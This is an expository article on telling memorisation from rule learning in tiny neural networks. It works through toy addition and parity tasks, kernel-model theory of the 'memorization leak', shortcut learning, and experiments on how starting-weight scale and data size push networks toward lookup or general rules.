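# Memorising a few training examples or learning a general rule: how to tell what a tiny neural network has learned

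## Two ways to fit the same few examples

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them using examples, each consisting of an input and its correct answer. If the examples are few and the network is large enough, it will usually get all of them right by the end of training. It may do so by computing the rule that produced the answers, or by storing a separate answer for each example, as a phone book stores numbers. Stored answers don't help with an input that wasn't among the examples.

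### The parts of a small network

A neural network is made of units. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. A large weight gives an input a strong effect on the total, while an input with a weight of zero has no effect. Units are arranged in layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden units. The networks discussed here can be very small. For *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (2023), Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained one with 24 hidden units and 3,216 weights to add numbers on a clock face with 67 hours.

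The training set is the set of examples used to train the network. The training loss measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones across that set, usually as the average squared error when the answers are numbers. A loss of zero means that the network gets every training example exactly right. The training algorithm starts with random weights. At each step, it calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this step many times, often thousands.

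A held-out input is one that the experimenter uses only for testing, not for training. With photographs, the held-out set is only a sample of the inputs the network might receive. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes the training error, which is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong, from the true risk, which is the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh input from the same source. Nobody can compute the true risk without knowing that source, so experimenters can only estimate it from a test set. In a toy task with a short, complete list of inputs, the experimenter can avoid this problem by testing all of them.

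### Eighty-one pairs and seventeen examples

One such task comes from *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024). The input is a pair of whole numbers, called components, each between −4 and 4, and the right answer is their sum. Each component has nine possible values, so there are 81 pairs. The training set is the 17 pairs that contain a 0. Nine pairs have 0 first and nine have 0 second, but (0, 0) is in both groups. The other 64 pairs are held out.

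The network has 18 inputs, nine for each position. The pair (3, 0), for example, switches on the input for "3 in first place" and the input for "0 in second place". This encoding doesn't indicate that 3 is larger than 2, so the network can learn about size only from the 17 answers.

Are 17 answers enough? That depends on what kind of function the network can compute. Suppose it gives a value to each component and adds the two, so that its answer is f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b), where u and v can be any two lists of nine values. The pairs with 0 in second place require u(a) + v(0) = a for every a. The pairs with 0 in first place require u(0) + v(b) = b for every b. Adding the two equations gives

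u(a) + v(b) + [u(0) + v(0)] = a + b.

The term in brackets is the network's output for (0, 0), which the training set fixes at 0. So f(a, b) = a + b on all 81 pairs, including the 64 that were not in the training set. The lists u and v can still vary, for example by adding 1 to every entry in u and subtracting 1 from every entry in v, but the outputs stay the same.

We can add a third term, w(a, b), which attaches a value to the pair as a whole. Lippl and Stachenfeld use "conjunction" for a particular combination of components that a network treats as a single item. They proved that in kernel models, a simplified kind of network in which only the final layer of weights learns, the answers on training pairs take this three-part form, while only u and v contribute on an unseen pair. The argument above no longer holds once w is included, because the network can set u and v to zero everywhere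 and store each training answer in w, with w(3, 0) = 3 and so on. It then answers all 17 training pairs correctly and gives 0 for all 64 others. Mixtures of this solution and the one that uses only u and v also fit the training pairs, but their held-out answers are too small by a constant factor.

Other networks need not fall back on 0. These four functions agree on every training pair:

| What the network computes | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) | (−4, 1) |
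|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| the stored answer for a training pair, 0 for anything else | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| whichever number lies further from zero | 3 | 2 | 3 | −4 |
| a + b + a × b | 3 | 2 | 11 | −7 |

The function in the second row only stores the training examples, but it still gets 12.5% of the held-out pairs right, because eight of the 64, such as (4, −4), happen to sum to 0.

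### Lookup, rule and shortcut

A lookup solution is a set of weights that answers each training example correctly using parts that serve only that example. A rule solution is a set of weights that answers all the examples correctly using shared parts, which also give the right answer on new inputs that the rule covers. In the 81-pair task, the value u(3) is a shared part because it contributes equally to the answers for (3, 0), (3, 2) and (3, −4), while the value w(3, 0) contributes to only one answer.

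A lookup solution relies on whatever distinguishes each training example from the rest. Pearce and colleagues built a task that makes this visible. The inputs were strings of thirty random 0s and 1s, and the right answer depended only on whether the first three digits held an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits were irrelevant to the answer but very useful for telling strings apart. Early in training on 1,200 strings, the network had large weights on digits throughout the string and did no better than chance on new strings. It learned to answer new strings correctly long after it had fitted the training set, a delay known as grokking. By then, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits had shrunk almost to zero.

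You can't tell from perfect training accuracy whether a network has memorised its examples or learned the rule, because the loss only compares its outputs with the right answers on the training set. Two networks that give the same outputs on those examples have the same loss, however they work inside. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, illustrates this with addition on a five-hour clock, where a table of three stored answers and the rule itself can both have zero loss on the three training examples. A perfect fit isn't evidence of memorisation either. Sterkenburg and colleagues review many cases in which networks fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new inputs, although statisticians long took a perfect fit as a warning that a model had absorbed the noise in its data.

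A network that neither looks up its training examples nor learns the intended rule may have learned a shortcut, which is easy to misclassify. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had been classifying the pictures by location.

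That network used a real feature, shared across all its pictures, that happened to predict the label, rather than storing the pictures themselves. A lookup solution fails on new inputs of the same kind because it has no stored answer for them, whereas a shortcut fails only when the experimenter changes the kind of input. Geirhos and colleagues point out that at least three rules would have worked on the stars and moons: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). They concede that the person who set the task decides which rule counts as the intended solution.

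The third row of the table above, "take whichever number lies further from zero", is a shortcut for the 81 pairs. It works whenever one of the numbers is 0, and it is wrong on all 64 held-out pairs. Training uses every pair that contains a 0, so none are left to test the network on. The lookup function and the shortcut both score badly on the 64 held-out pairs, so the wrong answers are more informative than the score. For (3, 2), an answer of 0 points to storage, and an answer of 3 points to the shortcut.

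Storage can also produce answers that look partly right. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) contrasts learners that follow a rule with exemplar-based learners, which label a new combination by the features it shares with the training examples. Given the pair (3, 2), an exemplar-based learner could average the answers to the two training pairs that overlap with it, (3, 0) and (0, 2). Those answers are 3 and 2, so it would answer 2.5. The same procedure gives exactly half the true sum on every held-out pair, so the answers rise and fall with the right ones and never have the wrong sign, even though the learner only averages stored answers.

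### How many functions fit

The four functions for the 81 pairs are a tiny selection of the possible ones. In *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture for a machine learning course at Purdue University, Chan (2020) counts every function that fits the training set in a smaller task. The inputs are the eight three-bit strings, and the answer to each is yes or no. The training set gives six answers: yes for 001, 010 and 100, and no for 000, 011 and 101. The other two strings, 110 and 111, can each be yes or no, so exactly four functions fit the data.

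Two of the four are reasonable rules. "Yes if there is exactly one 1" gives "no" for both missing strings. "Yes if the number of 1s is odd" gives "no" for 110 and "yes" for 111. So the six examples don't settle which rule the network should have learned, or whether it learned a rule at all.

At most one of the functions that agree with the training set is the intended rule. With yes/no answers and M unseen inputs, there are 2 to the power M such functions. For the 81 pairs, M is 64, so a yes/no task such as deciding whether the sum is positive has about 18 billion billion of them. If the answers can instead be any whole number from −8 to 8, the count is 17 to the power 64, a number with 79 digits.

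Chan concludes that, without further assumptions, a learner can do no better than guess on the missing inputs. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible seven-bit strings and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training strings did no better than chance, as expected from counting those functions. Trained networks did much better when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. Their explanation is that a network with random weights is already far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one, and that this bias persists through training.

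Sterkenburg and colleagues are not satisfied with this style of explanation. Classical theory has theorems that link a small class of candidate functions to good performance on new data. They know of no such theorem for the simplicity of a single function, and they argue that the explanation relies on the word "simple" where classical theory had a proof. For a toy experiment, this dispute matters less than a point both sides accept, which is that the training answers alone do not determine the unseen answers. A network's behaviour on held-out inputs therefore comes partly from its design and its training.

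### Proof that networks can memorise

This matters because networks are very good at storing arbitrary answers, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and trucks, and replaced every training label with a random one. This left no general rule to learn. They then trained standard networks as before. A large image network called Inception reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test photographs, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels and the same settings, it also reached 100% in training, but scored 85.75% on the test. A much simpler network, with one hidden layer of 512 units, reached 99.34% on random labels. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires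 rethinking deep learning?* that training performance may reveal "nothing at all" about performance on unseen examples.

Zhang and colleagues also showed mathematically that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any set of answers to n examples, where d is the number of input lines. For the 17 training pairs and 18 input lines, that is 52 weights. Almost any network someone would train on this task has more.

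The random-label result shows that networks of this kind can always memorise their training labels, so a perfect training score never rules memorisation out. It does not show that networks memorise in general. The same Inception network that could store random labels got most of the test photographs right when it was trained on real ones, which a bare list of stored answers can't do. In a follow-up, *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks from different random starting weights on the same random labels. These networks disagreed with one another on unseen images, whereas networks trained on real labels did not.

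Anyone who wants to say what a particular small network has learned therefore needs evidence beyond the training score, and it helps to collect that evidence in order. The first step is to understand how a network can store examples separately, since this predicts what a lookup solution will output on new inputs. The experimenter can then choose training settings based on which solution they favour, and decide which inputs to hold out before the first run. Control runs on scrambled answers show what score a network gets when there is no rule to find. Changing one part of a training input shows which parts the answer depends on, and inspecting the units shows whether different examples use the same ones. The experimenter should draw a conclusion about what the network learned only after these steps.

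## How a network can give each example its own pathway

A hidden unit that responds to one training example and ignores every other input is easy to build by hand. Each input is d bits, with a 1 written as +1 and a 0 as −1. The unit's weights are the bits of the input it stores, and it subtracts a threshold of d − 1 from its total. When the stored input arrives, every product of weight and bit is +1, so the total is d and the unit outputs d − (d − 1) = 1. Any other input differs in at least one bit, which turns a +1 into a −1, so its total is at most d − 2. Subtracting the threshold leaves −1 or less, which the unit replaces with zero. The weight from this unit to the output is the stored answer.

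The unit and its connections form an input-specific pathway, meaning that they matter for only one training example, or very few. Shalev-Shwartz (2016), in *Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides, uses units of this kind to prove that one hidden layer is enough to compute any yes/no function of d bits. Livni (2017), in *Lecture 6*, gives a similar proof with a hidden unit for each of the 2 to the power d possible inputs, and adds that a learner would need to see every input first: "this is not learning, this is memorizing". With 30 bits, this construction needs over a billion units. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) notes that a network this shallow must grow exponentially with d to be able to express every function. But a lookup solution only has to cover the training set, and storing n examples this way takes n hidden units, however long the inputs are.

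### Three-bit parity, stored and computed

This example uses the same six three-bit strings from Chan's lecture, with +1 for yes (001, 010 and 100) and −1 for no (000, 011 and 101). The intended rule is now parity, which gives +1 when the number of 1s is odd. The strings 110 and 111 are again unseen.

The lookup network has six hidden units, each with a threshold of 2. The unit for 001 has input weights −1, −1 and +1, and its output weight is +1, the stored answer. For 001, its total is 3, so it outputs 1. For 011, which differs in one bit, its total is 1, so it outputs 0. The other five units work in the same way, so the network is right on all six training strings. For 110 and 111, all six units output 0, so the network also outputs 0, which is neither of the two answers. If the designer had coded "no" as 0 instead of −1, this output would count as "no" for both strings, and the network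 would get 110 right by luck.

Lowering the threshold to 0 makes the pathways overlap. Each unit now outputs 3 for its own string and 1 for any string that differs from it in one bit. The network can still get all six training answers exactly right, with output weights of 2 for the 001 unit, 1.5 for 010 and 100, −2 for 000, and −1.5 for 011 and 101. The two unseen strings now get answers too, but both are wrong. The string 110 activates the units for 010 and 100, which are each one bit away, so the output is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, a firm "yes" when the right answer is "no". For 111 the output is −3. These errors occur because changing one bit always flips parity, so the training examples one bit away from an unseen string always have the opposite answer.

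A network can instead compute parity from a count of the 1s. Let three hidden units, A, B and C, all have the same weight on every bit and differ only in their thresholds. If k is the number of 1s, A outputs k, B outputs k − 1 and C outputs k − 2, with zero in place of anything negative. The answer is

−1 + 2A − 4B + 4C,

which gives −1, +1, −1 and +1 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Input | Right answer | Lookup, threshold 2 | Lookup, threshold 0 | Counting network |
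|---|---|---|---|---|
| the six training strings | +1 or −1 | all right | all right | all right |
| 110, unseen | −1 | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| 111, unseen | +1 | 0 | −3 | +1 |

Shared units carry over to new inputs only as far as the training examples have used them. Unit A is active on five of the six training strings and B on two (011 and 101). Both have the same activation on 110 as on 011, because each string contains two 1s, so the network gets 110 right. Unit C is active only when all three bits are 1, which never happens in training, so the six examples do not constrain its output weight. Without C, the network still fits all six but outputs −3 for 111, which matches the other reasonable rule for this data, "yes if there is exactly one 1".

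### What a kernel model can do with a new combination

Training rarely produces anything as tidy as these hand-built networks. To say what it does produce, Lippl and Stachenfeld work with the kernel models mentioned earlier, in which only the final layer of weights, the readout, learns. The answer is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the outputs of a layer of hidden units with random weights. There is an equivalent way to write the same answer, as a sum over the training examples:

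f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ).

K measures how similar the features of two inputs are, and training sets the coefficients a₁ to aₙ, one per example. The parity network with threshold 0 has this form, where K is 3 for identical strings and 1 for strings that differ in one bit.

The theorem concerns inputs made of components, where the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. This holds for the 81-pair addition task when a very wide random network supplies the features. The similarity then has three values, one for identical pairs, one for pairs that share one number, and one for pairs that share neither.

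Consider the pair (3, 2), which is not in the training set. No training example shares both numbers with it. Some share the 3 in first place, and their total contribution depends only on the 3. Others share the 2 in second place, and their contribution depends only on the 2. The rest all have the same low similarity to (3, 2) and add a constant. So the answer on a new pair is f₁(a) + f₂(b), a value for each component, with the constant folded in. A training pair gets one thing more, because it is fully similar to itself, and this extra similarity multiplies a coefficient that belongs to that pair alone. Its answer is

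f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b).

These are the u, v and w of the earlier example, with f₁₂ as the stored part. With three or more components, the output for a new input can also include values stored for part of that input, such as a pair of components that occurred together in training.

This restriction makes some rules impossible to learn. For example, in the parity task on two bits, a sum of one value per bit that gives −1 for 00 and +1 for 01 and 10 must give +3 for 11, where the right answer is −1. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that the same restriction makes kernel models fail at equivalence, where the model learns that A matches B and B matches C and must infer that A matches C. More training does not help, because no sum of separate values for A and C can express whether they match.

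### The memorization leak

Addition is a sum of separate values, one for each input, so a kernel model could in principle learn it perfectly from the 17 training pairs. It doesn't, because training produces a solution that partly memorises those pairs.

Gradient descent, the step-by-step training method described earlier, ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights if all readout weights start at zero. This sum is smaller when the weight is spread across features. If two equally strong features can each help to produce an output of 3, putting all the weight on one gives a sum of 3² = 9, while putting 1.5 on each gives 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. A feature that represents the pair (3, 0) as a whole will therefore get some of the weight, even when the feature for "3 in first place" could produce the output alone. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the "memorization leak".

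How much leaks depends on how strongly the features represent single components. Their measure is the salience S, which for two components works out as

S = (similarity when sharing one component − similarity when sharing none) / (similarity of identical pairs − similarity when sharing none).

S ranges from 0 to ½. When S is ½, sharing two components counts exactly twice as much as sharing one, and the features carry no information about the pair as a whole. When S is below ½, 1 − 2S is the salience of the conjunction, meaning the pair as a whole.

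*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) shows that a representation of this type is equivalent to one with separate features for the components, separate features for the conjunctions and a constant. It also gives the squared weight norm needed to use each group. The paper's task is ranking items. If we apply the same result to addition, a component value u needs a squared weight norm of u²/S, and a stored value w needs w²/(1 − 2S).

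Suppose S = 0.4 and the training pair is (3, 0). The value for 0 is 0 by symmetry, so u(3) and w(3, 0) must add up to 3. The penalty is 9/0.4 = 22.5 if the network relies on the component alone and 9/0.2 = 45 if it relies on storage alone. The split with the lowest penalty takes 2 from the component and 1 from storage, for a total of 4/0.4 + 1/0.2 = 15. This split gives exactly the right answer on the training pair. On a new pair containing 3, the stored 1 is missing, so u(3) contributes 2 instead of 3.

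The same thing happens to every other number, so all the held-out answers shrink by one common factor. This factor is the test slope, which is 1 for the rule and 0 for pure lookup. For a family of addition tasks, Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that it equals

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here p is the number of anchors, meaning numbers whose every pairing is in the training set. The 81-pair task has one anchor, 0, so p = 1. The proof assumes that the anchors average zero, as do all the numbers together. The formula follows from the quantities above. If 3 appears in training with p different partners, the model needs only one component value, u(3), but it would need p stored values, one for each pair. The advantage of the shared value therefore grows with p.

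At S = 0.4, one anchor gives m = 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Three anchors (−1, 0 and 1) give m = 1.2/1.4 = 0.86. Nothing else about the task enters the formula, so it makes no difference whether the held-out numbers lie between the anchors or beyond them, although people usually expect interpolation to be easier.

How well a network with a slope of 2/3 scores depends on the measure. Its predictions correlate perfectly with the true sums and always have the right sign, so it would score 100% if the task were only to classify each sum as positive, negative or zero. If each prediction is instead rounded to the nearest whole number and compared with the true sum, the score is 31%, by a count not taken from the paper. For a true sum s, the prediction is 2s/3 and the error is a third of s, so the rounded prediction is correct only if s is −1, 0 or 1. Of the 64 held-out pairs, six have a sum of −1, eight a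 sum of 0 and six a sum of 1, which makes 20 correct. The prediction for the pair (3, 2), for example, is 3.33 instead of 5.

With three anchors there are 36 held-out pairs, and the error is a seventh of the true sum. The network's outputs therefore round to the correct sum for the 18 pairs whose numbers have opposite signs, but not for the 18 whose numbers have the same sign. Even a weak representation of whole pairs makes some rounded answers wrong, because getting all 64 right in the one-anchor task requires a slope above 15/16, which needs S above 0.48.

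At S = ⅓, the slope with one anchor is exactly ½, and the model gives the same held-out answers as the learner that averages the two overlapping training examples. So for a kernel model there is no sharp line between partly following the rule and blending stored examples, and the slope measures how far the model is from either end.

### Why depth pushes a random network towards lookup

The salience depends on the network that supplies the features. Cheng and Lippl put the salience of the conjunction at about 0.15 for one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace a negative total with zero. S is then about 0.43, and the slope for the 81-pair task is about 0.74.

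Each further random layer lowers the slope. Lippl and Stachenfeld give a formula for how the similarity between two inputs changes from one layer to the next. Applied repeatedly to the 81-pair inputs, it gives a slope of about 0.51 after three hidden layers and 0.39 after five. By the fifth layer, pairs that share a number have a similarity of 0.81, and pairs that share nothing have 0.74, on a scale where identical pairs have 1. All distinct pairs now look much alike, and only identical pairs stand out. They also prove that S goes to 0 as the number of layers grows without limit. In that limit, the features respond only to the whole combination, and the model is a lookup table.

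This result applies to extremely wide random layers in which only the readout is trained. It does not mean that a deep network trained in the usual way becomes a lookup table.

Memorising individual examples well doesn't have to stop a model from learning the general rule. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes settings in which a kernel model with ReLU features fits random labels almost perfectly and still makes few errors when applying the rule.

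### A shortcut, with storage for the exceptions

In the addition task, the memorised part makes the answers too small. On another task, Lippl and Stachenfeld found that memorisation supported a shortcut, and the results were worse.

Each input consists of a context and two features. In context 1 the first feature determines the category, and in context 2 the second feature does. Each feature has six possible values, three indicating category 1 and three indicating category 2. The hardest version holds out for testing the 18 inputs whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1, leaving 54 for training.

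Leaving those inputs out unbalances the training set. This is what remains, with nine inputs in each cell of the last two columns:

| First feature points to | Second feature points to | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| category 1 | category 1 | 1 | 1 |
| category 2 | category 2 | 2 | 2 |
| category 1 | category 2 | 1 | 2 |

A model that ignores both features and answers "category 1 in context 1, category 2 in context 2" gets 36 of the 54 training inputs right. It can reach a perfect training score by storing each of the other 18 as a specific combination of all three components. On the held-out inputs, the right answer is category 2 in context 1 and category 1 in context 2, so the shortcut is always wrong, and the model has stored nothing that would correct it.

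Each kernel model got either 100% or 0% on the held-out inputs. The ones that failed had large weights on the context alone and on the full conjunction, as this account predicts. Models succeeded on the hardest version only if their features represented combinations of two components strongly relative to single components, which depends on the network's depth and type of unit. In an easier version that left out fewer combinations, the context predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, and a much wider range of models succeeded.

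A score far below chance on new inputs, such as 0%, suggests that a part of the network shared by all inputs has learned the wrong thing. Random guessing would get about half of the new inputs right, and there is no reason for a lookup network that doesn't respond to new inputs to get them all wrong.

### How well the theory fits trained networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained image networks in the usual way, updating every layer. Each input combined two pictures, either handwritten digits or small photographs. Each picture category had a hidden number, and the network had to output the sum of the two numbers. Because they drew many pictures from each category, the network could not succeed by recognising individual images, but it could still treat a combination of categories as a single item.

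On new combinations, the networks' average answers rose roughly in a straight line with the true sum but were too small. Larger training sets raised the slope, as the formula predicts, except at four anchors, where training on the middle values gave a smaller slope than training on the outer ones. When the researchers placed the two digits closer together, both S inside the network and the slope were lower. On the context task, the networks did better than chance on the two easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest.

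So the direction of these effects carries over to the digit networks, but the predicted numbers don't. S changed substantially while those networks trained, which cannot happen in a kernel model, and the slopes did not lie on the predicted curve. The theory fit even less well for 1,800 existing models that other researchers had trained to separate the properties of simple shapes. Those models' errors on addition did not tend to fall as S rose.

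Plain ReLU networks on the addition task departed most clearly from the kernel formula. With 0 as the only anchor, their held-out answers were too small, as expected. With −4 and 4 as the anchors, their answers were exactly right, although the formula gives a slope of about 0.85 for a single random hidden layer. With −2 and 2, they were right for numbers between the anchors and wrong for numbers further out, a distinction that is absent from the formula. These networks changed their hidden features during training, which small starting weights encourage. The formula is therefore useful for recognising partial storage from a network's answers, which follow a straight line with a slope below 1, but it doesn't reliably predict how much partial storage a particular network will have.

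### Storing examples without a unit for each

The "conjunction" part of a kernel model is a mathematical grouping of features. It doesn't have to correspond to a particular unit in the network, and a network can store arbitrary answers without a separate unit for each.

*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, a short, informal blog post by Boris the Brave, describes a small network trained on a table of random bits. The network learned the whole table, storing about two bits per weight and spreading the storage across all its hidden units. A hand-built example shows how this can work. The table has three rows, 111, 010 and 101, and two hidden units are enough for its nine entries. One is active where row 1 or 3 meets column 1 or 3, and the other where row 1 or 2 meets column 2. Adding their outputs gives the table. Each unit is active for several entries even though there is no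 rule behind the answers, so shared units alone don't show that a network has learned a rule.

An earlier paper from the AI company Anthropic, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), studied a toy model in which stored examples share hidden units. The network was trained to copy its input to its output through a bottleneck of two hidden units. The input had 10,000 features, of which about ten were active in a typical example. Two hidden units cannot carry 10,000 features, so training determined what the network represented.

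With few training examples, the network represented the individual examples. Each one produced two hidden values, and plotting these pairs as points gave a regular polygon with one example at each corner. The features were scattered in no obvious order. Each example's pathway in this network is a direction instead of a unit. An example matches its own direction better than its neighbours' directions, and a threshold removes the weaker matches, much as in the parity network. With thousands of examples, the network represented features instead, placing five at the corners of a pentagon and largely ignoring the rest. Between these extremes, the arrangement was messy, and the error on new inputs rose to a peak and then fell as examples were added.

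The researchers called this a very preliminary investigation, and they had chosen the set-up to make the effect as strong as possible. Anthropic published later checks as comments on the same page, and these support the general pattern. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, found the same three stages. His networks needed about 20,000 examples to learn features, compared with 5,000 in the original, and nobody could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, also found the rise and fall in error with a tenth as many features and with other measures of loss.

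Jermyn also asked what sets the point at which features take over. It depended on how often each feature occurred in the training set. The networks switched at roughly ten occurrences of each feature, though the pattern was less clean with more hidden units. Changing the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, had no effect on the switching point. The effect of feature frequency resembles the role of p in the slope formula, where a component value becomes more worthwhile the more examples it serves. However, the kernel model shifts gradually, and at S = 0.4 it would reach a slope of 0.95 with ten anchors.

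Repeating an example had the opposite effect. Jermyn included one example five times in a training set of 30,000, which was large enough for the network to learn features. The network gave that example its own corner alongside four features, in place of the fifth feature.

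## Training settings that favour lookup or the rule

The kernel formula assumes that the hidden features stay fixed during training, but they changed in the plain ReLU networks that learned addition exactly. How much the features change depends largely on the size of the random starting weights, which the experimenter sets. The number of examples, the penalty on large weights, the size of the network and the length of training also affect whether a network learns a lookup solution or the rule.

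### The size of the starting weights

With large starting weights, the hidden units respond to the inputs in many different ways before training begins. Small adjustments are enough to fit the training answers, so the network stays close to a kernel model. With small starting weights, the units output almost nothing at first, and training has to build up the features. Each example that a feature helps with strengthens it, so a feature that helps with many examples grows faster than one that helps with a single example.

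In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. (A different Zhang led the random-label experiments.) A transformer reads a sequence of symbols, and its attention layers copy information between positions. Each input is a sequence such as 23, 1, 2, 43, 46, 74, 54, 44, 72. The symbols 1 to 4 stand for operations: 1 adds 5, 2 adds 1, 3 subtracts 2 and 4 subtracts 8. Every sequence contains two operations in a row, and the right answer is the result of applying them in order to the number just before them. Here that gives 23 + 5 + 1 = 29, and the remaining numbers are distractors.

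Four operations make 16 ordered pairs, and 14 of them followed the rule in training. The pair (3, 4) should subtract 10, but the researchers trained the network to subtract 6 instead. They held out (4, 3). Given a number x followed by (4, 3), a network that has learned the four operations separately will answer x − 10, while a network that treats each pair as a single item, regardless of order, will answer x − 6, as it learned to do for (3, 4).

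The test shows how a network arrives at its answer, and neither answer is a mistake. Order makes no difference for pairs that follow the rule, since adding 5 and then 1 is the same as adding 1 and then 5. Copying the answer from the mirror pair is therefore a reasonable guess, and the researchers note that (4, 3) has no natural target.

The researchers set the scale of the starting weights with a number γ. The starting weights of a unit with d inputs have a standard deviation of 1/d^γ, so a larger γ means smaller weights. For a unit with 400 inputs, γ = 0.5 gives a typical weight of 0.05 and γ = 0.8 gives 0.008. Networks with small starting weights answered x − 10 for the held-out pair. Networks with larger starting weights answered x − 6, and in part of that range they did so nearly always. With the largest starting weights, the deeper networks got fewer than 90% right even on training pairs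 in new sequences.

Zhang and colleagues explain these outcomes by how much each network has to learn. With small starting weights, the network can fit the rule-following pairs by learning just four operations, but it must also store (3, 4) as an exception. With larger starting weights, it learns ten items, one for each pair regardless of order, and stores an answer for each combination of item and number. There are 80 possible numbers, so it would have to store 800 answers. With very large starting weights, it stores each training sequence individually, and a new sequence matches nothing it has stored.

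The pattern may be less clean than it looks because of how the researchers chose their scores. For each setting and seed, they trained with nine learning rates (the size of the training steps) and kept the highest score for each of the two answers, then averaged over three seeds. A setting can therefore appear to favour an answer that most of its runs did not give. However, they found the same trend in four runs with the larger GPT-2 design.

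Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed the planted exception in a follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They held out both orders of the last two operations, so x − 10 became the only right answer, and averaged the results over three runs. With weight decay fixed at 0.01, performance depended on the size of the starting weights. Networks with the largest starting weights did poorly on new sequences even for familiar pairs. Those with middle-sized starting weights got familiar pairs right but failed on the two new ones, and those with the smallest got both kinds right.

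Within the middle range, networks with larger starting weights often gave different answers for the two orders of the new pair, while those with smaller ones usually gave the same answer for both. So as the starting weights shrink, a network stores larger groups of inputs as one item, from whole sequences to ordered pairs, then unordered pairs, then single operations.

The follow-up also includes an image generator that earlier researchers had trained on four of the eight combinations of two colours, two shapes and two sizes. When asked for a small red circle, a combination it hadn't seen, it drew a small triangle with the default starting weights but the correct circle with smaller ones. On two language tasks, SCAN and COGS, small starting weights with strong weight decay did better than large starting weights with weak weight decay. Both settings changed at once, so these comparisons don't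 show how much each contributed.

### How a recurrent network merges its states

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) gives the clearest account of why small starting weights and plenty of data favour a rule. The experiments used a recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, called its hidden state. The network had 100 hidden units, so its hidden state was a list of 100 numbers. The task was again parity (whether the number of 1s is odd), but for strings of any length. The training set was every string of up to ten bits, about 2,000 in all.

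A lookup solution to this task is a tree. The network starts in one state, and each bit takes it to a new state that no other string reaches. It can store an answer for each state and get every training string right, but the tree ends after ten bits. The rule needs only two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing, so these two states work for strings of any length.

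During training, van Rossem and Saxe recorded the hidden state after every string and counted nearly identical states as one. At first few states were distinct, because small starting weights make all states similar. The number then grew until the network had a complete tree. When the training loss reached zero, the states began to merge, and soon every transition led back to an existing state. At that moment the error on long strings dropped for all lengths at once. The trained network worked on strings of up to 10,000 bits, the longest they tried.

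Training can merge states even when the tree already gives the right answers. Take 0110 and 1100, which both contain two 1s. The right answer is the same for both whatever bits follow, so the network doesn't need separate states for them. If their states differ slightly, so will the network's answers, and at least one of those answers will be slightly wrong. Training can fix this by making the output insensitive to the difference or by moving the two states together. Moving them together corrects the answers for all the strings that continue from them.

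By modelling two nearby states in a network flexible enough to move them freely, the researchers worked out when the gap closes completely. The two histories must require the same answer after every continuation in the training set, and

C < N × G^(n−m).

- G is the factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the difference between two states. Smaller starting weights give a smaller G, and the theory assumes that G is below 1.
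- m is the length of the shorter of the two histories. The network has shrunk the difference at every step, so the squared gap between the states starts out roughly proportional to G^m.
- n is the length of the shortest continuation. A gap now affects an answer n steps later only after further shrinking, which contributes G^n. In this training set n is 0, because the network must also answer at the end of the history itself.
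- N is the number of continuations in the training set. Each one adds to the pressure to close the gap.
- C is an unknown constant that depends on the design of the network.

Multiplying both sides by G^m gives C × G^m < N × G^n. The left side reflects how far apart the states start, and the right side how strongly the training answers pull them together.

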